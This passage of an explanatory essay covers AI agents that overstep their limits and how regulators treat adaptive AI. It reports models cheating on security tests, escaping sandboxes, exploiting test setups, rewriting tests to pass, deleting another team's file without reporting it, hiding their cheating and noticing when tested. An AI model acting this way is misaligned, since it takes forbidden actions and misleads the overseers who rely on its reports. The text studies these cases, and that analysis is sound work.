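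The second premise is nearly true by definition, so it is more useful to ask what real agents represent and value. A denied permission is ambiguous because the administrator may have withheld it on purpose or forgotten to grant it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how much it helps to state the rules clearly. He gave 22 models 23 security exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The rate of cheating was 33.0% under the ordinary instructions and 8.5% when the instructions listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

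About three-quarters of the cheating disappeared once the rule was explicit. Some of it may have come from models that didn't know the limit, although the warning also gave them a reason to respect it. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to, so knowing a rule is evidently not enough to make a model follow it. The Decoder describes records in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

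The third premise is true of any agent with enough freedom, but it matters less if software enforces the limit. If no password is exposed and the backup is also locked, the agent can't read the table, whatever it values.

### Whether better search means more breaches

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only with a further assumption. Suppose the coding agent finds a forbidden route with probability *f* and, independently, a permitted route with probability *g*. An agent indifferent to the limit picks at random when it finds both, so it breaches the limit with probability *f*(1 − *g*/2). An agent that prefers permitted routes breaches it only when it finds a forbidden route and no permitted one, which happens with probability *f*(1 − *g*).

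The table treats *f* and *g* as equal and uses them to measure the agent's ability. In the last column, *g* is zero because no permitted route exists.

| Probability of finding each kind of route | Breaches by an indifferent agent | Breaches by an agent that prefers permitted routes | Breaches by either agent if no permitted route exists |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 25% | 50% |
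| 0.9 | 49.5% | 9% | 90% |

The indifferent agent breaches the limit more often as it becomes more capable, as the argument implies. The other agent breaches it more often at first and then less often, because a very capable agent nearly always finds a legitimate way to do the job. An agent that treated the limit as binding would never breach it, but would fail at some tasks. So the conclusion follows only if an agent's regard for limits doesn't improve with its ability to search.

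The last column is the most worrying, because a mild preference for permitted routes gives no protection when there are none. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one such case, a security exercise that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage.

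### Tools that advise and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed avoiding the problem by building AI that never acts. Mateusz quotes his description of how a tool differs from an agent in *Bounded AI might be viable*. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. The tool then displays a summary of the calculation, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's model for the tool was Google Maps, which ranks routes and shows them to a driver. He wrote that such a system has "no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind".

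In tool mode, the coding agent would list its ideas for getting round the missing permission, and a programmer would presumably reject using the old password. The programmer would choose with the limit in mind, although the search would still give it no weight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year that this works for Google Maps because drivers understand roads and can judge a route. If a far more capable system showed a plan that nobody could understand, a person's approval would offer little protection.

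Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). His first argument is economic. If an assistant proposes 600 commands an hour and a programmer needs 30 seconds to judge each one, the programmer can review only 120 an hour. The programmer's company must then accept a fifth of the possible speed, pay four more reviewers, or let most commands run unread. A competitor that chooses the last option will be faster and cheaper.

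Gwern's second argument is that agents become better than tools even at the tools' own work, because agents can choose what to learn from. A system that decides which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think will generally do better than one that only processes what it receives. Scan-reading software could be more accurate, for example, if it could order another image when the first was unclear.

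Mateusz also raises a problem of definition. An assistant that only "recommends" commands still complies with the wording of a rule against agents even if its owner writes a script that runs every recommendation.

Software development has mostly gone the way Gwern predicted. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that agents now routinely run commands, edit code and call other programs. They note that each permission makes an agent more useful and its mistakes potentially more serious. This is evidence about what companies want to buy, but it doesn't show that Karnofsky was wrong about safety. Some narrow tools, such as the router assistant, are still tools in his sense, because they give advice and leave the customer to act on it.

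### General problem-solving or bounded services

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that training also creates pressure towards agency. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training a system to succeed at hard problems strengthens habits that help with almost any problem, such as persisting after a failure and using whatever is at hand. Nothing confines these habits to the job the developers wanted them for.

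One example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested on a security exercise in 2024. The server it was meant to attack had failed to start, so the exercise should have been impossible. The model found an opening in the test setup and used it to get the answer.

Soares argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that developers may not be able to fix this by training away one bad behaviour at a time. If a forbidden strategy would work, training doesn't change that, and a good enough problem-solver may rediscover it through a series of innocent-looking steps. Kouremetis found something a little like this when he made his instructions stricter. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. But total cheating fell sharply, so the models replaced only part of the cheating that the instructions had stopped.

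Drexler, who distinguished competence from learning, argues that hard problems don't require a system with open-ended goals. He proposes AI services that each deliver a bounded result for a particular task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The coding agent, for example, might get one hour and $20 of computing to repair one program. A plan that would only bring benefits next month has no value for this task, and using more resources than the task needs counts against the agent. Drexler argues that many such services together could provide everything people want from a superintelligent agent, including developing new services.

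Limiting a tool's time and resources helps address the fear that it will pursue some long-range plan of its own, but is less effective at preventing it from acting without permission. A tool can use an old password within an hour, and pressure to save time and money may make it especially likely to take that shortcut. A limit on resources helps only if it also covers the password and something enforces it.

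Services can also combine in ways nobody intended. For example, a malicious email led Alhindi's team of invoice-paying agents to change a supplier's bank details.

The main disagreement is over whether valuable work divides into tasks whose results people can check. Repairing the report program does, but running all of a company's software for a year is harder to divide because somebody has to decide which tasks come next. Drexler would leave the overall direction to people, while Gwern would expect them to hand it over to an AI as soon as a competitor did.

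### Leaving out one ingredient

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, warns against building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He considers systems with only one or two of these much easier to control. A protein-folding program is highly intelligent in one field, and a driverless taxi is highly autonomous at one job, but neither could take over most of what people do.

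The test is easy to apply to the router assistant, which has little autonomy. A coding agent is a borderline case. Its job is narrow, but it usually runs on a general model, works unsupervised for hours and can reach anything connected to its computer. To bring it back within Aguirre's limits, the company could make it ask for approval more often, give it a weaker model, or cut the model down to programming skills. More approvals would slow the work, and a weaker model would do it less well. The pruning experiments suggest that cutting a model down to certain skills is not yet reliable.

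In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no autonomy. One part is a world model that generates theories to explain observations. The other answers questions using those theories, weighted by how probable they are. The system would estimate what is true without trying to bring anything about. Karnofsky's tool could have the same machinery as an agent with the last step removed, whereas Bengio and colleagues want training itself to produce no goals, so they avoid training the system to imitate or please people.

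They also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before the coding agent used the old password, the guardrail would estimate the probability that this would cause harm. If the estimate was 0.3 and the company's threshold was 0.01, the guardrail would block the action. It would still have to recognise limits that nobody had written down, but unlike the agent, it would gain nothing by overlooking them.

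A company could undo the design with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask the system which action would best achieve a goal and then carry out the answer. Predictions may also influence the events they forecast. Mateusz lists several counterarguments to the idea that a tool has no wants, including *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a predictor whose forecasts have this effect. A forecast that a bank will collapse may come true because people act on it, and training that rewards accuracy would then reward such forecasts.

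### Bounded AI

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes a Bounded AI, which can have large effects only within a chosen domain and must obey constraints even there. Its designers have to answer four questions: how large its effects can be inside the domain and outside it, and how easily people can interrupt those effects in each place. For the coding agent, the answers might be as follows.

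| | Bounds on effects | Means of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | The agent can change only a copy of the report program. | A programmer approves each change before it reaches the live program. |
| Outside the domain | The agent has no passwords, email or internet connection. | An operator can stop the agent at any time. |

Interrupting a system helps only if people notice a problem and act before the damage is done. An operator can't stop a deletion that takes a second, so the bottom row depends mostly on its first cell. Mateusz similarly wants stronger bounds outside the domain, where designers usually have less control. People also need more assurance that they can interrupt a system when they are less certain of its effects.

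The proposal depends on the conjecture that there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities, where a system is able enough to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but its combined abilities are below the level that could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. If this zone exists, developers can aim for it with systems that are very strong in some areas and weak in others.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, is the best example of such a system. Mateusz also cites the uneven abilities of general models in early 2025, when o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. That evidence is now weaker because general models have since become much better at unfamiliar games. Mateusz acknowledged that the unevenness might not last.

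It is also unclear whether a system that starts in the zone will stay there. Mateusz mentions that it could cross the ceiling by learning, by modifying itself or because its surroundings changed. Learning after deployment can directly undermine the bound. Even a frozen coding agent could become more dangerous if the company connected it to the payroll system.

### When the helpful ability is the harmful one

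The conjecture is most doubtful in domains where the abilities a tool needs to do its job also let it do harm. Mateusz calls these domains high-risk and considers them common, with examples including driverless cars, medical research and psychotherapy.

For some jobs, the abilities a tool needs are easy to separate from those it doesn't. Mateusz's laboratory assistant, which searches for new drugs, needs to be good at chemistry and experimental design, but not at persuading people or copying itself to other computers, so its makers can try to leave those abilities out. Knowledge of dangerous chemistry is harder to leave out, because understanding which compounds are safe involves understanding which are poisonous.

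For a software engineering agent, the list of forbidden abilities conflicts with the job. Mateusz would forbid the agent the ability to introduce security flaws deliberately, but a programmer who can recognise and remove a flaw knows what one looks like and could put it back. Similarly, a psychotherapy program has to understand what changes a distressed person's mind. In these domains, even the minimum capability the job requires may be more than is safe.

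A developer can instead leave a dangerous ability in the model and limit who can use it, as Anthropic has done with its latest models. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has classifiers that block high-risk security tasks and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests. Organisations that pass a check can apply to use Mythos.

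This is consistent with Mateusz's proposal, which distinguishes a model from the system around it and requires only that the whole system be bounded. But it changes the conjecture, because the system's safety now depends on how well the classifiers and checks work rather than on something the model can't do. These safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version and considers the safeguards equally robust, which suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

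### Goal misgeneralisation

The early experimental evidence on overreach came from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

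The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward, so nothing favoured the intended goal. When they placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the problem became much less common.

In another of their games, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in levels where keys were scarce, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them after it had more than it could use. The agent treated a means as an end, much as a system trained with a curiosity bonus may keep exploring when it no longer helps.

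These agents did a slightly different job well, rather than breaching a limit to do the job they were given. The same can happen to a coding agent if its training rewards it when a program passes its tests. "Make the program work" and "make the tests pass" earn the same reward until the agent meets a test it can rewrite, because it can then pass the test without making the program work.

### How often agents overstepped in 2026

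By late 2026, several organisations were measuring how often agents on current models take such shortcuts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

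The table shows 8 of the 20 models. Four of the rates come from Gray Swan's own page and the other four from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
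| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Small differences, such as 0.8% versus 1.1%, probably mean little, because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times.

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Pogorelec reports that the rate was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

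Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a breach. O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models did. An administrator who wanted the agent to stay inside would count all of those cases as breaches, while one who cared only about misuse would count far fewer.

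Breaches also occurred outside simulations. AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards, and its task was only to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

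### Capability or training

Breaches do not appear to rise with capability. In Gray Swan's results, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the most capable public models, have breach rates near the bottom of the range. The highest rate belongs to a model from Google's cheaper Flash line. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on security exercises, but it found no clear trend with capability. It infers that training methods, including training meant to keep models within bounds, substantially affect this behaviour.

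The two versions of Mythos support this reading. Version 5.2 breached its sandbox much less often than version 5, although it was no less capable. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an intermediate release, on tasks with checkable answers. Mythos 5.2 also rediscovered 89.6% of known security flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, though the two models had almost the same rate of breaches.

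AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It reports that GPT-6 Astra overstepped its instructions in simulated security tests more often than two earlier, weaker OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table, but the two tests are too different to show that OpenAI corrected the problem.

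Comparisons between models can't answer this question, because models differ in both capability and training. The seven lowest rates in Gray Swan's test all came from models by OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the strongest models and may also train hardest against cheating. A very capable model may also keep to its limits partly because it interprets them more accurately, or more often finds a permitted way to do the task.

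Experiments that keep the model fixed are more informative. In Kouremetis's study, the same 22 models cheated about a quarter as often under stricter instructions. O'Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96% with measures such as describing the sandbox's rules, checking actions before they ran, and giving models a way to report weaknesses. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine these rates. Training can also raise them. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

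No published experiment has yet given models of several sizes the same training and compared their breaches. The evidence so far suggests that training is the main influence on how often today's agents overstep, but leaves open whether greater capability would raise the rate if training stayed the same. This counts against treating the argument's conclusion as a general law. It doesn't refute the premises, since every model AISI tested still tried to cheat sometimes.

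A low breach rate in a test may also overstate how well an agent will behave at work. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. But the sandbox scenarios were deliberately tempting, so agents might breach their limits less often on ordinary tasks.

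Capability matters more for the harm each breach can do. Mythos's breach rate fell to about a thirteenth of what it was, but if the average breach became 20 times as damaging over the same period, the expected damage would still have risen by more than half. AISI warns that more capable models may find shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. AISI's models didn't consistently admit their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Records of what agents did have been more useful so far. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with some deception, 5 of which could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the collected incidents effectively disabled a monitor or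 erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

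## What do regulators require of tools that adapt?

A company that runs a coding agent can mostly decide for itself what counts as overstepping. Regulators also set limits on tools that read scans, fly aircraft or prescribe drugs, and often must approve them before anyone may use them. To approve a tool, a regulator needs evidence that a particular version does a stated job well enough. Suppose the hospital's tumour-finding software was right on 950 of 1,000 test scans, all of adult chests. Those results don't establish how well the software works after it changes its own weights, or when doctors use it on children, because the test covered only the original version and adult patients.

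The evidence for software that runs on a language model can stop applying in less obvious ways. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) notes that an assistant's behaviour can change without any change to the product's own code, because the supplier of the underlying model releases a new version or someone updates the documents the assistant consults. Zhou also warns that advice outside the stated scope can breach regulatory limits even when it is correct. If an assistant meant to explain a clinical program's settings recommends the right treatment, it may be right only by chance, because nobody has tested how often its treatment advice is correct.

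### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act allows systems to learn after deployment, and it defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness". Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain products and AI used in areas such as education and immigration. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

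The provider's own documents determine a system's intended purpose. Two further definitions, set out by the European Commission, cover changes to the system or its use:

- Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems.
- A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

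The definition of foreseeable misuse stops a provider from escaping responsibility by describing a tool's purpose narrowly. If doctors will predictably try the tumour software on children, the provider's risk management has to cover that use, even if the manual specifies adults.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. For example, the provider of the tumour software might document that the software will adjust each month its threshold for reporting a tumour, always keeping it between 0.4 and 0.6. Moving the threshold to 0.55 would need no new assessment, but moving it to 0.7 would fall outside the plan and would need one if it affected compliance.

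*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this feedback loop can itself cause distribution shift.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have tumours, and the software flags 500 scans, including 90 of the 100. Doctors check only the flagged scans, and the hospital records everyone else as healthy. If the software is trained on these records, the 10 tumours it missed count as correct results, so it will probably keep missing tumours like them. Doctors could counter this by also reading a random tenth of the unflagged scans, but they would have to read 950 extra scans to find one missed tumour on average, nearly tripling the number they read.

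Providers must also monitor their high-risk systems in use. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing promptly with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

### What applies in late 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

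Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the delay doesn't affect the Act's prohibitions or the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which already apply. Most transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, so the internet provider must already make sure customers know its router assistant is an AI system, unless that is obvious.

The postponement also affects how much providers will want to change their products. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

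The rule reasonably spares old products, but it also gives providers a reason to leave them unchanged. Suppose the tumour software goes on sale in 2027 and starts to fail on a new scanner in 2029. The provider would take on every high-risk duty only if it redesigned the software, though medical-device law would apply either way. It is also unclear whether new weights alone would count as a change of design.

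### Models with no single purpose

The Act's approach works well for a tool with one job, but not every system has a single job. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the idea of an intended purpose to product-safety law, where it suits products such as toys and lifts. The European Commission adopted this approach in a white paper in February 2020. Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, but the Commission kept the approach in its 2021 proposal.

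Lawmakers added provisions for general-purpose systems late in the process, after ChatGPT had become popular. Boine and Rolnick compare this to fitting a square peg into a round hole, because the rest of the text was built around end uses. They were writing about a June 2023 draft, but the difficulty remains in the final definitions. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that definition, a chess engine's performance is easy to measure, but there is no obvious way to measure the performance of a system that people use for recipes, contracts and medical questions.

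The final Act deals with this partly by separating models from systems. The maker of a general-purpose model has duties that depend on the model and its capabilities, however it is used. A company that builds the model into a product for one job becomes the provider of a new system and specifies its purpose, so the Act can be applied to the router assistant with little difficulty.

A general assistant sold for no particular job is harder to fit into these rules. If a school used one to grade entrance exams, that would be a high-risk purpose the seller never assessed. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties. This makes whoever chose the use responsible, but a school is much less able than the developer to test a language model.

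### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for makers who want to retrain their software every few months. Since December 2022, federal law has explicitly let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again.

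According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts: a description of the specific changes the maker intends; a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with the pass marks fixed beforehand; and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, within a set margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank. If, for example, the original detects 90% and the margin is two percentage points, the maker may release a retrained version once tests show that it gives significantly fewer false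 alarms and still detects more than 88%.

Each update is compared with the original device rather than the latest version, which prevents a gradual decline in performance. If each update only had to come within two percentage points of the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80% without any of them failing.

In a second scenario, the retrained software turns out to be able to predict instability before it begins. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the maker can't add this ability to the device's stated uses or market it until the FDA has reviewed evidence for it in a new application.

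The table shows three more of the FDA's examples.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Using two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering a version to patients instead of doctors |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Also detecting collapsed lungs, even if it does so equally well |
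| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at particular hospitals | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The ventilator example shows that the maker must follow the approved method even when the change itself is approved. Otherwise, it could measure the new version in several ways and report the most flattering result.

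A plan can also cover what the FDA calls "continuous learning", where software makes changes automatically. In a statement on the approach, the FDA suggested that diagnostic devices could adapt to local conditions, so different hospitals might end up with different versions. Under the guidance, makers should say how they will monitor automatic changes, how often, and whether they have a plan for returning a device to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version serves the same purpose as the regular resets used for models that trained on their own predictions.

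The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version of this guidance. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, and must stay within the device's intended use. The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized.

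These plans also weaken the case for letting each copy of a tool learn on its own, which was partly that a tested release may take a long time to arrive. With an authorised plan, the maker still has to test the release but doesn't have to wait for another review. The main limitation is that a plan covers only changes the maker thought of and could define a test for.

### Learned and learning systems in aviation

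Aviation regulators distinguish between learned and learning systems. Engineers train a learned system before approval and then freeze its weights, so the program that flies is the one they tested. A learning system keeps changing its weights in service. The X-15's controller, which adjusted itself by a fixed rule, doesn't fit neatly into either category.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration made it a guiding principle to distinguish systems that are frozen after training from those that keep learning in use, and said the two need different methods of assurance. The EU's aviation agency, EASA, published guidance the same year that covers only models that developers train and freeze before approval. Neither document is binding, but they show that regulators are starting with frozen systems.

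Their caution is easier to understand given how safe an airliner must be. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must generally be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. They therefore rely heavily on analysing the design, which is much harder if the program keeps changing afterwards.

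The AI Act affects aircraft only indirectly. The European Union's 2026 amendments require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include the duty to control feedback loops. This allows for future rules on learning systems, but it doesn't create a way to get such a system approved.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

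Utah is trying a different approach, giving an AI tool more freedom as evidence from real patients accumulates. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the profession must also sign the agreement. The office describes these agreements as 12-month tests that provide evidence before the state changes its laws permanently, and says they don't endorse the product.

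Utah made an early agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) runs for 12 months. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the state made exceptions to several laws, including those on professional licences and on who may do what in medicine. A doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

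A state could use the same method for new prescriptions. Suppose it let a company's AI prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a doctor would approve every prescription before it took effect. For the next 400, a doctor would review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor would review only a weekly sample.

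A new prescription takes more judgement than a renewal, because no doctor has already chosen the drug. Limiting the AI to one condition would make that judgement easier. The short list of treatments would also limit the harm from a mistake, since the wrong acne cream is unlikely to be fatal.

The number of patients in each stage determines how much it can show. If a doctor finds no serious error in the first 100 cases, the state can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases with no serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. A 0.6% error rate may be good enough for acne cream but would be far too high for a drug that can be fatal at the wrong dose. These limits assume that the AI and the kinds of patients it sees stay the same. If the company replaced its model after the 300th patient, the earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the new model, and the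 count should arguably start again.

Sampling is a weak way to find rare errors. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong and a doctor reviews a random 10%, the doctor has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the 10. If such errors keep happening, reviews should eventually find them, but some patients will have used the wrong treatment by then.

### How the rules treat the five degrees of adaptation

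None of these regulators uses the five degrees of adaptation, so the table is an interpretation of how their rules would apply. Utah's agreements don't fit into it, because their published stages cover what the AI may prescribe and how closely doctors check it, but not how the AI itself may change.

| Degree of adaptation | High-risk system under the AI Act, once the duties apply | US medical device | Aircraft system |
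|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | One assessment | One authorisation | Existing approval methods |
| Robust policy | One assessment | One authorisation | Within EASA's 2024 guidance if the policy is a trained model |
| In-episode adaptation | One assessment, if the weights and purpose stay the same | One authorisation, on the same condition | Possible with frozen weights, but harder to test |
| Post-deployment learning | Allowed without reassessment for changes documented in advance, with feedback loops controlled | Allowed within an authorised plan | Outside EASA's 2024 guidance |
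| Open-ended learning | New assessment for each substantial modification | New application for each significant change outside the plan | No established route |

The rules probably don't do enough to address in-episode adaptation. They mostly concern whether a system has changed since its approval, and a language model with frozen weights hasn't. Yet its behaviour may change during a long conversation or after someone replaces the documents it uses. A regulator that checked only whether the weights were the same would miss the changes Zhou describes.

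A provider can document in advance that a threshold will stay between 0.4 and 0.6, but not which tasks an open-ended learning system will generate. Whenever the system learned something that affected its safety or purpose, someone would have to notice the change, and the provider would then have to stop the system and apply again.
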